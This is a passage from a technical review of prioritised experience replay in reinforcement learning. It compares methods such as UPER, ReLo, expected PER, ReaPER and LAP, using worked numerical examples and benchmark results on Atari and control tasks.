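UPER used an ensemble of ten predictors and was trained three times on each of 57 Atari games. Its median score stayed above those of all the comparison agents throughout training. In the most informative comparison, every agent used the ensemble and only the priority differed. UPER's priority still outperformed TD error, uniform sampling and the epistemic estimate without the division by noise. Training took about 162 hours with the ensemble, compared with 150 for the original prioritised agent.

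The Atari evidence has some weaknesses, including only three runs per game. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues also tuned UPER's step size, optimiser and priority exponent on five games, while the agents from earlier papers kept their published settings. The paper singles out two of those games, Asterix and Chopper Command, for the largest improvements. A smaller experiment with another type of agent used five games in which earlier work suggested that TD-error priority was useless or harmful. UPER did better than TD-error priority on four of them and about equally well on the fifth, with two runs each.

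It is also unclear how much of the Atari gain came from avoiding noise, because the games are nearly deterministic, as Schaul and colleagues noted. Some targets may still look random to the agent because the screen hides part of the game's state or because the agent explores with random actions. UPER's priority worked better in the ensemble comparison, but that result doesn't establish the cause.

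### Does the distance term bring the noise back?

The distance-to-target term appears to let back in some of the noise that UPER tries to exclude. This is an inference from the formulas that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues published. They don't make this argument themselves, and no experiment supports it.

D compares the ensemble's prediction with the learning target from a stored transition, which contains the sampled reward and next state. By the same algebra as before, D averages (m − Q)² + Var(Y), which includes all of the aleatoric part. For the fully learned action with noise of standard deviation 2, the predictors agree and E is close to zero, but D still averages 4, so the "epistemic" total averages about the noise variance when it should be zero.

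Dividing by A limits the harm. If A is correctly estimated at 4, the priority of such a transition averages about 0.27. It would also average 0.27 if the noise had a standard deviation of 20, because the noise level cancels out. If the ensemble still predicts a small variance of 0.01 for the noiseless transition that is wrong by 0.5, that transition's priority is ½ log(1 + 0.25/0.01), or about 1.6. UPER would draw it roughly six times as often as the noisy one, whereas TD-error sampling would draw it a third as often.

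The priority of a noisy transition still never falls to zero, even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it. A lucky or unlucky outcome also keeps a high priority for as long as it stays in the buffer. If a reward is three standard deviations from the mean, its priority is ½ log(1 + 9), about 1.15, or four times the average for noisy transitions. The bandit test could not fully reveal this problem because the agent discarded each reward after replaying it.

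In the Atari version, the next state adds more noise. The formula averages the squared gap over all the quantiles predicted for that state, so the spread of future returns counts as error even when the immediate reward was certain. UPER therefore greatly reduces the influence of noise but does not isolate epistemic uncertainty. Replacing the single observed target in D with an estimate of its mean would address the problem directly, if the agent could learn that mean accurately.

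An appendix to the paper describes another weakness of epistemic estimates. If a network is too limited to represent the right answer, part of its apparent epistemic error never goes away. Suppose two transitions have reducible errors of 1 and 3. Sampling in proportion to these errors would split the draws 25% to 75%. Adding a permanent error of 10 to each changes the split to 46% to 54%, which is close to uniform replay.

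### Reducible loss

Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss*, proposed ReLo, a score that takes less compute. They adapted it from a method in supervised learning that uses the loss of a second model, trained on separate data, to estimate how much error on an example is unavoidable. Subtracting this loss from the main model's loss gives the reducible part.

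A reinforcement learner has no fixed data set from which to hold anything back, so ReLo uses the target network instead. This is an older copy of the value network that many agents already keep in order to compute steadier learning targets. The score is

ReLo = loss of the current network − loss of the target network

with negative values set to zero and a small constant added. If a noisy reward gives a learning target of 4 and both networks predict 2, both squared losses are 4 and ReLo is zero. If the current network has drifted away from an answer that the older copy still gets right, ReLo is high and the agent revisits the transition. The method needs no extra training, only one more pass through the target network.

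ReLo can be zero either because the outcome is random or because neither network has learned the transition yet, since the two networks can be equally wrong in both cases. When the current network has improved on the older copy, ReLo is negative and clipping removes it. ReLo may therefore detect forgetting better than learnability. New transitions start with high priority, so the agent has at least an early chance to learn from them. Sujit and colleagues also found that unclipped values tended to be positive on average, so clipping discarded little information.

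Noise doesn't cancel perfectly either. Suppose the correct mean is 2, the older network predicts exactly 2 and the current one predicts 2.1. If the learning target is −2, the squared loss is 16 for the older network and 16.81 for the current one. ReLo is therefore 0.81, although the current network's real error is only 0.1. This effect shrinks as the two networks' predictions get closer.

Noise can make TD-error priority worse than uniform replay, but it doesn't always do so. Sujit and colleagues built a seven-by-seven grid to show how TD-error priority can fail, with a reward of 2 in the far corner and a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5 in one state near the centre. Over 50 runs, prioritised replay sampled the noisy state very often and failed to solve the task with the experience available. Uniform replay and ReLo did not oversample it, and both performed better. In the noisy gridworld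 of Carrasco-Davis and colleagues, however, TD-error priority beat uniform replay. Their agent also learned directly from new experience and used replay as a supplement, which may have protected it from the noise.

The benchmark results favour ReLo over TD-error priority overall, with large differences between tasks:

| Task | Uniform replay | TD-error priority | ReLo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (Gym) | 2,624 | 523 | 3,435 |
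| Quadruped Run | 613 | 496 | 834 |
| Cheetah Run | 762 | 832 | 660 |
| Seaquest (MinAtar) | 16.1 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| Space Invaders (MinAtar) | 45.4 | 37.4 | 38.5 |

Walker, Quadruped Run and Cheetah Run are simulated robots, and MinAtar is a set of simplified Atari games. Each score is an average over five runs. ReLo's advantage was clearest on tasks where TD-error priority did worse than uniform replay, such as Walker and Seaquest. On 24 full Atari games, ReLo had the higher average in 15, TD-error priority in eight, and they tied in one. These agents trained for only 2 million frames instead of the usual 200 million, and scores varied so much between runs that many of the differences could be due to chance. Sujit and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of which transitions ReLo prioritises to future work.

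### Expected PER and the limits of the noise explanation

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, average out the noise before computing the priority. Their method, expected PER, trains a second estimator h(s) to predict the average TD error in a state. After each observed error δ, h(s) moves a small step towards δ. The priority is the size of this learned average, not of the latest error. When the agent chooses its own actions, the estimator depends on the action as well as the state.

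If an action's estimate is correct and its reward is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below the mean, the absolute TD error is always 2. Expected PER instead bases priority on h, a learned estimate of the average TD error. The errors of +2 and −2 cancel in that average, so the transition's priority would eventually fall to near zero, while a noiseless transition whose estimate is wrong by 0.5 would have a priority of 0.5. In principle, this priority is exactly the epistemic part of the error, the part that more learning can remove. However, h takes time to learn and can be wrong. Some algorithms already learn such an average for other purposes, so they need no additional estimator to use expected PER.

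Panahi and colleagues tested it on a chain of 50 states. The agent started at the left end and moved left or right at random, and the only reward came at the right end. The task was to estimate the value of each state under this random policy. In the noisy version, the researchers added lopsided noise with a mean of zero to the final reward. They tuned several methods, then compared them over 30 runs.

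Noise harmed a simplified form of prioritised replay that sampled transitions in direct proportion to their absolute TD error. Expected PER did better. The standard algorithm of Schaul and colleagues was more robust than either, even though it still ranked transitions by noisy TD errors. Panahi and colleagues attribute this to its importance weights and to the small share of uniform samples in their version of the algorithm. The simplified method had neither, and it also lacked the exponent α. The harm from noise therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm as well as on the score, and a demonstration without these protections overstates the risk to the standard method.

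Removing noise did not make prioritised replay reliably better than uniform replay, which suggests that noise is not the main reason prioritisation disappoints. In the chain without reward noise, expected PER estimated values faster than uniform replay when the agent stored them in a table, but the advantage was smaller with a neural network. When the agent chose its own actions in the chain, expected PER performed poorly with a table, and with networks the results overlapped too much to separate the methods. Panahi and colleagues then trained neural-network agents on four small control problems, with 100 runs each, and no prioritised method learned faster than uniform replay.

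Expected PER did show one benefit in these experiments. In Cliffworld, a grid where falling off a cliff brings a rare and very large penalty, agents trained with it had fewer sudden collapses in performance than agents trained with uniform replay or ordinary prioritisation.

Panahi and colleagues conclude that noise does not explain why uniform replay performs so well against prioritised replay. This is convincing for their own tasks but less informative about noisy environments, because their control problems have largely predictable dynamics, so expected PER had little noise to remove. The noisy bandit and the two gridworlds still show that a large share of updates can be spent on random outcomes. Prioritising by a noise-free score can also select samples poorly, and they trace one such failure to the way neural networks spread errors in their learning targets from state to state.

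## High error from wrong learning targets and out-of-date scores

A TD error can mislead a sampler even in a deterministic environment. The learning target may be wrong, because it contains the agent's own estimate for the next state. Expected PER doesn't fix this, because averaging the TD errors doesn't remove a bias they share. The stored score may also be out of date, because the network keeps changing after the agent computes the score.

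### Distance to another estimate

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, related the TD error to the value error, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value. On average,

TD error = γ × (value error of the next estimate) − (value error of the current estimate)

Errors in the same direction therefore largely cancel. If an agent overestimates every value by 1 and the discount is 0.99, the average TD error is only −0.01. If each estimate is instead wrong by 1 in a random direction, the absolute TD error averages 1. A shared overestimate would have to reach 100 to produce a TD error of that size.

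This cancellation is often harmless for a sampler, because an update towards an equally wrong target changes little. If the agent overestimates every value in an episode by 1, the final transition has a TD error of −1, because it has no next estimate to cancel the error. Prioritised replay rightly samples that transition first.

The cancellation is harmful when the buffer lacks the transition that would expose the bias. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so all true values are zero. The data contain only the move from the first state to the second. If the agent values the first state at 99 and the second at 100, the TD error is 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0, and the transition gets the lowest possible priority even though the first state's estimate is wrong by 99. If the agent correctly values the first state at 0 but still values the second at 100, the TD error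 is 99. The transition then gets a very high priority, and training on it would make a correct estimate wrong.

The same problem appeared in standard benchmarks. Fujimoto and colleagues trained some value functions to minimise TD error directly and others in the usual way, by moving each estimate towards a fixed target. Direct minimisation gave smaller TD errors but larger value errors, even with a million transitions from the policy being evaluated.

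Pleiss and colleagues work out when an update makes an estimate worse. Let e be the value error before the update and let ε be the target bias, the learning target minus the true value. The TD error is then δ = ε − e. An update with step size η changes the value error from e to e + ηδ, so the squared value error changes by

(e + ηδ)² − e² = η²δ² − 2ηe² + 2ηeε

The first term adds error that grows with the size of the step. The second is the reduction in error from correcting the estimate. The third raises the error whenever the estimate and the target are wrong in the same direction.

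Suppose the true value is 0, the estimate is 1 and the learning target is 3. Then e = 1, ε = 3 and δ = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves to 1.2, further from the true value. The three terms are 0.04, −0.2 and 0.6, so the squared error rises by 0.44, from 1 to 1.44. Now suppose a second transition has the same estimate and true value but a correct target of 0. Its TD error is −1, and training on it lowers the squared error by 0.19. At α = 1, prioritised replay draws the harmful transition twice as often as the helpful one.

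An inaccurate target can still be useful. In the same example, a target of −5 would improve the estimate by moving it from 1 to 0.4. Small steps improve the estimate when the target is on the same side of it as the true value. The absolute TD error gives no information about whether the target is on that side.

### ReaPER's reliability score

An agent can't measure target bias directly, so ReaPER, the method of Pleiss and colleagues, infers it from the TD errors later in the same episode. The target for the final transition is simply the observed reward. The target for the transition before it depends on the agent's estimate for the final step, and so on back to the start. Large errors late in an episode therefore cast doubt on the targets for everything earlier. For transition t in an episode of n transitions, the reliability is

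Rₜ = 1 − (|δₜ₊₁| + … + |δₙ|) / (|δ₁| + … + |δₙ|)

In its basic form, ReaPER samples in proportion to Rₜ × |δₜ|. The full version adds two exponents to soften extreme values, giving Rₜ^ω × |δₜ|^α. The table shows an episode with absolute TD errors of 4, 1, 1 and 2.

| Absolute TD error | Reliability | Prioritised replay, α = 1 | ReaPER, α = ω = 1 | Prioritised replay, α = 0.6 | ReaPER, α = 0.4, ω = 0.2 |
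|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| 1 | 0.625 | 12.5% | 11.6% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 14.0% | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 37.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |

The first transition has the largest error, but half of the episode's total error comes after it. At full strength, ReaPER samples the first transition exactly as often as the last, which has half the error but a fully reliable target.

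The difference is smaller in the last two columns, which use the exponents from the experiments. ReaPER also had a lower α in those experiments than ordinary prioritised replay. Lowering α to 0.4 without a reliability score would reduce the first transition's share from 39.5% to 34.4%, so most of ReaPER's reduction in that share comes from weaker selection pressure. The last transition's larger share comes from the reliability score. The published comparison lowered α and added the reliability score at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed to the results.

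### The assumption behind the proof

Pleiss and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, ReaPER leaves a smaller expected value error than ordinary prioritised replay, which in turn leaves a smaller one than uniform replay. The central assumption is that, along an optimal trajectory, the target bias never exceeds the sum of the later absolute TD errors:

|εₜ| ≤ λ × (|δₜ₊₁| + … + |δₙ|), with λ ≤ 1

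This holds if outcomes are predictable and the agent always rates the recorded next action highest. The target bias is then the discounted value error of the next estimate, and that error equals the next target's bias minus the next TD error. Repeating this substitution until the episode ends gives the target bias in terms of later TD errors alone.

The assumption can fail when the agent prefers an action that the episode doesn't contain. Suppose the last recorded action is worth 1 and the agent estimates it correctly, but it wrongly values another action in the same state at 5. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the previous transition's target, so without discounting that target is 5 when it should be 1. The only later TD error in the episode is zero, so the bound is zero even though the bias is 4. ReaPER therefore gives the wrong target a reliability of 1. An agent that keeps exploring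 will eventually try the overrated action and correct its estimate, so Pleiss and colleagues say the assumption depends on sufficient exploration and stable function approximation, and acknowledge that it may fail early in training. For a fixed policy that isn't optimal, they add a constant to the bound.

They tested the assumption in the Blind Cliffwalk with 4 to 10 states, using either a table or a very small network, and ran each setup 100 times. The bound always held, and λ fell as the agents improved. The Cliffwalk is a favourable test here too, because it is predictable and small enough for the agent to explore fully.

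The proof also assumes that larger TD errors go with larger value errors, and the examples from Fujimoto and colleagues cast doubt on this. It is better read as an account of when ReaPER should help than as a guarantee that it will.

ReaPER doesn't solve the noise problem either, and its formula suggests that it could make the problem worse at the end of an episode, because the final transition always has a reliability of 1, even if its reward is random. In an episode with absolute errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, where the last is pure noise, basic ReaPER gives the noisy transition 89% of the draws, compared with 67% under ordinary prioritised replay at α = 1.

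### ReaPER's results

A simulation best shows what the reliability score adds. Pleiss and colleagues used one successful episode with a final reward of 1 and no discounting, so every true value is 1. They set some of the initial estimates to 1 and the rest to 0. In a four-step version with estimates of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the first three transitions all have an absolute TD error of 1. A greedy sampler might therefore replay the second transition and overwrite its correct estimate with the next step's wrong estimate of 0. ReaPER scores the third transition highest, and replaying it corrects the target for the second. In episodes of 10 to 100 steps, greedy sampling by TD error got slower as more targets became unreliable, while the greedy form of ReaPER always matched the best possible order.

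ReaPER also needed fewer training steps to reach a set score in three small control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander), based on medians over 20 runs.

| Task | Fewer steps than uniform replay | Fewer steps than prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 41.4% | 32.6% |
| Acrobot | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| LunarLander | 37.1% | 21.1% |

On a representative set of ten Atari games, ReaPER beat ordinary prioritised replay in eight and tied in two, with a median improvement in peak score of 23%. When the agent saw one frame at a time instead of four, the median improvement grew to 35%. The larger improvement fits the theory if missing information makes learning targets less reliable, but the experiment didn't measure target bias.

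Peak scores are a weak measure because each is the best of 200 single-game evaluations, so it partly reflects luck. This is regressional Goodhart in the evaluation itself. This luck affects all the samplers, but it makes the exact size of the improvement uncertain.

### The overestimation loop

A neural network can make a wrong target worse, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. Panahi and colleagues observed this in their 50-state chain with a single reward at the end. With a table of values, all three prioritised methods learned faster than uniform replay. With a small neural network, the error of the simplified method, which has no importance weights, rose sharply before falling to the level of the other two.

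The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. The rewarding transition has a large TD error, so the sampler draws it very often. Each update raises the estimate for the last state, and the network generalises the increase to neighbouring states. These overestimates raise the learning targets for transitions that lead into those states, which produces new large errors and more oversampling. Eventually the overestimation spreads along the whole chain.

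True values in the chain fall quickly with distance from the reward. With the experiment's discount of 0.99, a state ten moves from the reward has a true value of about 0.24, and a state in the middle of the chain about 0.03. A network that generalises by raising all its estimates together is therefore badly wrong for most states.

To test the explanation, Panahi and colleagues computed the learning targets with a target network, the older copy of the value network, which they refreshed every 1, 100 or 500 steps. Refreshing it every step amounts to having no separate copy. The early rise in error shrank as they refreshed the copy less often, and at 500 steps the estimates developed much as they did with a table. This supports the explanation, since a fixed copy prevents an update from immediately raising the next target. The agent still learned only slightly faster than with uniform replay,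 because an infrequently refreshed copy also slows the spread of correct values back along the chain.

The standard prioritised algorithm and expected PER didn't show the early rise. Panahi and colleagues suggest that importance weights again protect the standard algorithm. Expected PER may benefit from its randomly initialised error estimates, which keep it from concentrating on a few transitions.

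van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, had earlier studied the same kind of instability on Atari. The "deadly triad" is the combination of function approximation, learning targets built from estimates, and off-policy learning, which can make value estimates grow without limit. One of their examples is an agent with a single weight w, which values one state at w and the next at 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. If w is 1 and the discount is 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8 and its TD error is 0.8. The update raises w, which raises the second state's value twice as fast, so the next TD error is even larger.

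In a simple version of this example, the second state leads back to itself. Its TD error is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, so training on that state pulls w back down. An agent that trains on states as often as it visits them makes most of its updates on the second state, and w shrinks to zero. Prioritised replay at α = 1 would draw the first state four times as often as the second. Without importance weights, w would initially grow almost three times as fast as it would if both states were sampled equally.

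On Atari, van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 variants of DQN on each of 57 games. They clipped the rewards so that no true value could exceed 100, which meant any larger estimate had to be wrong. The share of runs with such estimates rose as they increased α from 0 to 2. It was highest, at 61%, for plain Q-learning without a target network, and lowest for agents that used the older copy to evaluate the next state. Estimates often climbed above a million before returning to plausible values, but they did not grow without limit in any run. The overestimation loop is therefore a risk outside the chain too, but common safeguards reduce it considerably.

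Generalisation also doesn't explain every failure of prioritisation. When the agent in the chain chose its own actions, uniform replay beat the simplified method even with a table of values, which can't generalise. This was partly because most implementations of prioritised replay allow the same transition to appear several times in a batch, so after the first visit to the goal the rewarding transition can fill much of it. When Panahi and colleagues prevented duplicates, the simplified method improved markedly, and by the end it came close to outperforming uniform replay. The same change brought no clear benefit with neural networks.

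### Out-of-date scores and poor coverage

The agent updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, so many priorities in a large buffer are old. With the buffer and batch sizes that Schaul and colleagues used on Atari, an agent that sampled all transitions equally would replay each one about once every 31,000 updates. The network can change a great deal in that time. A priority that is too low can persist for much longer than one that is too high, because the agent draws that transition less often.

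Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) measured the harm from out-of-date errors in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*. They first trained a network to fit a curve that oscillated quickly in its left half and slowly in its right half. Sampling by error should help here, since the left half takes longer to learn. It did when they recomputed every error after each update. When they updated only the errors of the samples in the latest batch, as prioritised replay does, the network learned more slowly than with uniform sampling. Full recomputation helped similarly in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. They used a very small network for this test so that each update would disturb the estimates for many other states.

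Pan and colleagues also identified poor coverage of the environment as a problem that accurate scores can't fix. A sampler can choose only from what the buffer contains, and early in training the buffer may cover a small part of the environment. In their continuous gridworld, the buffer contained few states from the right half or the top left. On the curve-fitting task, reducing the training set to 400 examples removed much of the advantage of sampling by error, even with every score up to date.

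Pan and colleagues' remedy, Dyna-TD, uses a model of the environment to generate new states. It starts from a known state and repeatedly moves in the direction that increases the absolute TD error, with some random noise. The error is computed with the current network, so the score is always up to date. The search can also reach states the agent has never visited. Dyna-TD outperformed prioritised replay on four small tasks, mainly with a perfect model of the environment. With a learned model, the search could favour states where the model is wrong. Pan and colleagues derive a limit on how far a learned model can distort the choice of states, but this limit depends on the model being reasonably accurate.

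Panahi and colleagues got a different result when they recomputed all priorities in the 50-state chain every 10 or every 1,000 steps. This slightly helped the simplified method when it used a table of values, but it didn't help any method that used a neural network. The early rise in error remained, and the standard algorithm did worse when they recomputed its priorities too often. They also tried a version with fresh priorities and no duplicates on four control tasks, including Mountain Car, where it learned no faster than uniform replay.

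The studies differ in network size and tuning, so the two Mountain Car results don't directly contradict each other. Pan and colleagues chose a network with 16 units per layer to make staleness severe, while Panahi and colleagues used 64. A more basic reason fresh scores may not help is that if the learning target is wrong, recomputing the TD error more accurately only makes the sampler follow a misleading number more closely. Stale scores may even help by keeping the sampler from reacting to every new overestimate, though neither study tested this.

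Recent work still treats out-of-date priorities as a practical problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that priorities that aren't refreshed can reflect past training more than current learning value. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) proposes "faded" prioritised replay, which samples the older of two transitions less often when their TD errors are equal. This limits the influence of old scores, but a recent transition can also have a wrong target.

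A more radical option is to drop the TD error and sample by age alone. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) presents a sampler that draws each transition with a probability that falls smoothly with age but never reaches zero. A transition's age is always known exactly and doesn't depend on any value estimate, so neither target bias nor staleness can distort it. Age is still a proxy, since the agent may have nothing to learn from a new transition. On simulated humanoid robots, agents using this sampler learned faster than those using uniform or prioritised replay when they replayed few transitions per step of experience. With more replay, they performed about as well as agents using uniform sampling, which then also reaches most of the recent transitions.

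### Conflicting results on small control tasks

The experiments of Pleiss and colleagues suggest that even ordinary prioritised replay is better than uniform replay. Their figures imply that it reached the set score in about 13% fewer steps in CartPole, 10% fewer in Acrobot and 20% fewer in LunarLander. Panahi and colleagues found no prioritised method ahead of uniform replay in CartPole, Acrobot, Mountain Car or Cliffworld. The two studies share two tasks but differ in several ways:

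| | Pleiss and colleagues | Panahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 20 | 100 |
| Agent | Double DQN | DQN |
| Step size | One published value per task | Tuned for each method |
| Buffer size | 100,000 (CartPole), 50,000 (Acrobot) | 10,000 |
| Transitions replayed per step | 32 (CartPole), 128 (Acrobot) | 64 |
| Measure | Steps until a set score | Performance throughout training |

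The step size is probably the most important difference. Prioritised replay typically makes larger updates, so the best step size can differ between samplers. If all samplers share one step size, one can win simply because that value suits it. Panahi and colleagues tried seven step sizes for each method, with 30 runs each, then tested each method's best one in 100 new runs. The new runs prevented lucky results during tuning from inflating a method's final score.

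The measures also differ in whether they include performance after an agent first reaches the threshold. Pleiss and colleagues stopped training at that point, which they judged by the average score over five episodes. An agent whose performance fluctuates may reach the threshold early and then fall back, and a curve averaged over the whole of training would show that drop.

Double DQN and a larger buffer could both have favoured prioritisation in the experiments of Pleiss and colleagues. Double DQN reduces overestimation, which might protect prioritised replay from the feedback loop, and a larger buffer gives the sampler more transitions to choose from. The amount of replay, which mattered so much for Korniak and colleagues, doesn't explain the conflict. Pleiss and colleagues reported a gain from prioritisation both in CartPole, where they replayed less than Panahi and colleagues, and in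 Acrobot, where they replayed twice as much.

We should expect some disagreement even between careful studies. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) added each of Rainbow's components, including prioritised replay, to DQN and removed each from the full agent. They ran every variant 100 times on CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Mountain Car, with tuned settings, and found that a component's effect varied by task.

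The study by Panahi and colleagues is the stronger evidence on whether prioritised replay beats uniform replay in small control tasks, because it used more runs and tuned every method. Pleiss and colleagues show that prioritisation can help at commonly recommended settings. But they didn't tune the step size separately for each sampler, and Panahi and colleagues didn't test ReaPER, so it is unknown whether ReaPER's advantage would remain after such tuning.

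## How sampling by error changes the objective and misleads the policy

Prioritised sampling causes two problems besides those that come from wrong learning targets and out-of-date scores. Drawing high-error transitions more often changes the quantity that training minimises, so an agent can settle on a wrong value even when every score and target is correct. In agents that use one network to estimate values and another to choose actions, transitions that are useful for training the first may make the second worse.

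### A sampling rule is also a loss

Training adjusts a network to reduce a loss, usually the squared TD error. The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each update. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proves that any loss on non-uniformly sampled data has the same expected gradient as some other loss on uniformly sampled data.

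A transition's average effect is the size of its update multiplied by how often the agent draws it. If two transitions have TD errors of 1 and 3, uniform replay with squared error draws each half the time, and the second produces an update three times as large. The agent could instead draw them in proportion to their errors, 25% and 75% of the time, and train on the absolute error, whose gradient has the same size for every transition. The updates would then be equally large, but the second would happen three times as often. On average, both procedures move the estimates in the same direction.

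The same reasoning applies to prioritised replay. Let the loss be |δ|^τ / τ, where τ = 2 gives squared error. Three factors determine how strongly a transition affects the estimate:

- the size of the gradient, |δ|^(τ − 1)
- the probability of drawing the transition, proportional to |δ|^α
- the importance weight, proportional to |δ|^(−αβ)

Their product is |δ|^(τ − 1 + α − αβ), which is the gradient of a loss with the power

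τ + α − αβ

With squared error, α = 0.6 and no correction (β = 0), the effective power is 2.6. With full correction (β = 1), it returns to 2. The derivation assumes that every priority is up to date and that the small constant ε is zero.

Pan and colleagues prove the special case in which sampling in proportion to the error turns a squared loss into a cubic one, and they offer this as a reason why prioritisation can speed up early learning. The gradient of the cubic loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of 3 produces a gradient of 9 instead of 3, while an error of 0.5 produces one of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Under certain conditions, gradient descent on the cubic loss therefore brings the total error below a given threshold sooner. Part of the apparent benefit of choosing informative transitions may simply come from taking larger steps on large errors.

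### An estimate that is no longer the mean

Squared error draws an estimate towards the mean of the observed targets, which is what a value function should represent. A higher power gives more weight to targets far from the estimate. Suppose an agent has taken the same action in the same state three times and observed targets of 0, 0 and 1. At a power of 2.6, its estimate Q settles where the downward and upward pulls balance:

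2 × Q^1.6 = (1 − Q)^1.6

This gives Q ≈ 0.39, although the mean is 0.33. At that value, the transition with a target of 1 has the largest error, so the agent draws it 39% of the time instead of a third. Q is the correct average of this distorted sample. The table shows where Q settles under other settings.

| Loss | Sampling | Effective power | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Uniform | 2 | 0.33 |
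| Squared | α = 0.6, β = 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Squared | α = 0.6, β = 0.4 | 2.36 | 0.38 |
| Squared | α = 0.6, β = 0 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| Squared | α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0.41 |
| Absolute | α = 0.6, β = 0 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Absolute | Uniform | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the median of the three targets. Minimizing absolute error always gives the median, and powers between 1 and 2 give a value between the median and the mean.

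The distortion depends on how lopsided the outcomes are. If targets of 0 and 1 are equally common, minimizing the absolute error raised to any power above 1 gives an estimate of 0.5. If a reward of 1 arrives once in a hundred attempts, the mean is 0.01, but the estimate under an uncorrected sampler with α = 0.6 settles at about 0.054. The agent would then prefer this gamble to a certain reward of 0.03, which is three times the gamble's mean. It would also exaggerate the expected loss from an equally rare penalty by the same factor of about five.

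Noisy outcomes therefore waste updates and can also shift the answer the agent converges to. Full importance weighting removes the shift but not the waste, since the agent still draws the noisy transitions more often. Schaul and colleagues raised β to 1 over training, so the bias in their version is largest early on.

### Replacing the sampler with a loss

Fujimoto and colleagues used the equivalence to design two methods. Loss-adjusted prioritised replay, or LAP, uses the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and absolute beyond that. It samples with the priority

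max(|δ|^α, 1)

so all transitions with errors below 1 are equally likely. The effective power is 2 for small errors and 1 + α for large ones, and never exceeds 2. The second method, prioritised approximation loss or PAL, applies the equivalent loss to uniformly sampled transitions.

With targets of 0, 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, and LAP recovers the mean exactly. With targets of 0, 0 and 10 and α = 0.4, it settles at about 1.5, below the mean of 3.3. Uncorrected prioritised replay with squared error and α = 0.6 would settle closer to the mean, at 3.9. LAP thus replaces a bias towards outliers with a bias towards the median. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this reasonable because the median is less sensitive to extreme targets, and many targets contain unreliable estimates.

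They first tested both methods on simulated robots with TD3, an algorithm that uses separate networks for values and actions. The scores are averages over ten runs of three million steps each.

| Task | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | LAP | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |
| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
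| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| Humanoid | 6,438 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |

The clearest gain was on Humanoid, the hardest task, where ordinary prioritised replay did worse than uniform replay. LAP and PAL did not differ meaningfully on any task, so any improvement came from the new loss, and choosing transitions by their TD error added nothing measurable. Limiting the influence of large errors was not enough on its own, since the Humanoid score fell to 5,040 with the plain Huber loss and uniform replay.

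Fujimoto and colleagues attribute prioritised replay's poor record in robot control to its bias towards outliers. But the simulators are almost fully predictable, and if the same action in a given state always led to the same target, minimising any power of the TD error would give the same estimate in a table of values. The bias must therefore have another source. It could be the random noise that TD3 adds to the next action when it computes a target, or the compromise a neural network makes between transitions it can't fit all at once. The experiments don't separate the two.

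Sampling did matter on ten Atari games with Double DQN. LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine games, with a median improvement of 25%. PAL improved on uniform replay by a median of 7%, compared with 15% for ordinary prioritised replay, and did worse than prioritised replay in six games. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that prioritisation helps more in games with rare or long-delayed rewards.

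Two procedures with the same average gradient can differ in how much their individual updates vary. Suppose three transitions have errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, all in the same direction. Uniform replay with squared error takes a step equal to the sampled error, so its steps average 0.4 but range from 0.1 to 1. Sampling in proportion to the error and training on a suitably scaled absolute error takes a step of 0.4 every time. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this combination has the lowest variance of any with the same expected gradient. Prioritisation can therefore be useful even if the TD error is unrelated to learning progress.

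The Atari version of LAP switches from squared to absolute error when the error reaches 0.01 instead of 1, because errors in these games are smaller. With α = 0.6, its effective power is therefore 1.6 for nearly all errors. In the three-target example, this would give an estimate of 0.24, which is further from the mean than the 0.38 given by prioritised replay with squared error and β = 0.4. Removing bias therefore probably doesn't fully explain LAP's success on Atari.

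### Actors that follow a critic

Q-learning chooses an action by comparing the estimates for all available actions. A robot that can set each joint to any torque has infinitely many actions, so researchers use actor-critic methods for such tasks. One network, the critic, estimates Q-values, and another, the actor, outputs the action. To update the actor, TD3 takes a state from the replay buffer and the action the actor would now choose there. It computes how the critic's estimate would change if that action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor in the direction that raises the estimate. This step doesn't directly use the recorded action or reward, so the sampler affects the actor mainly by deciding which states it trains on.

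The actor is trained to maximise the critic's estimate, which is a proxy for the true return. The actor can therefore learn to favour actions whose return the critic overestimates.

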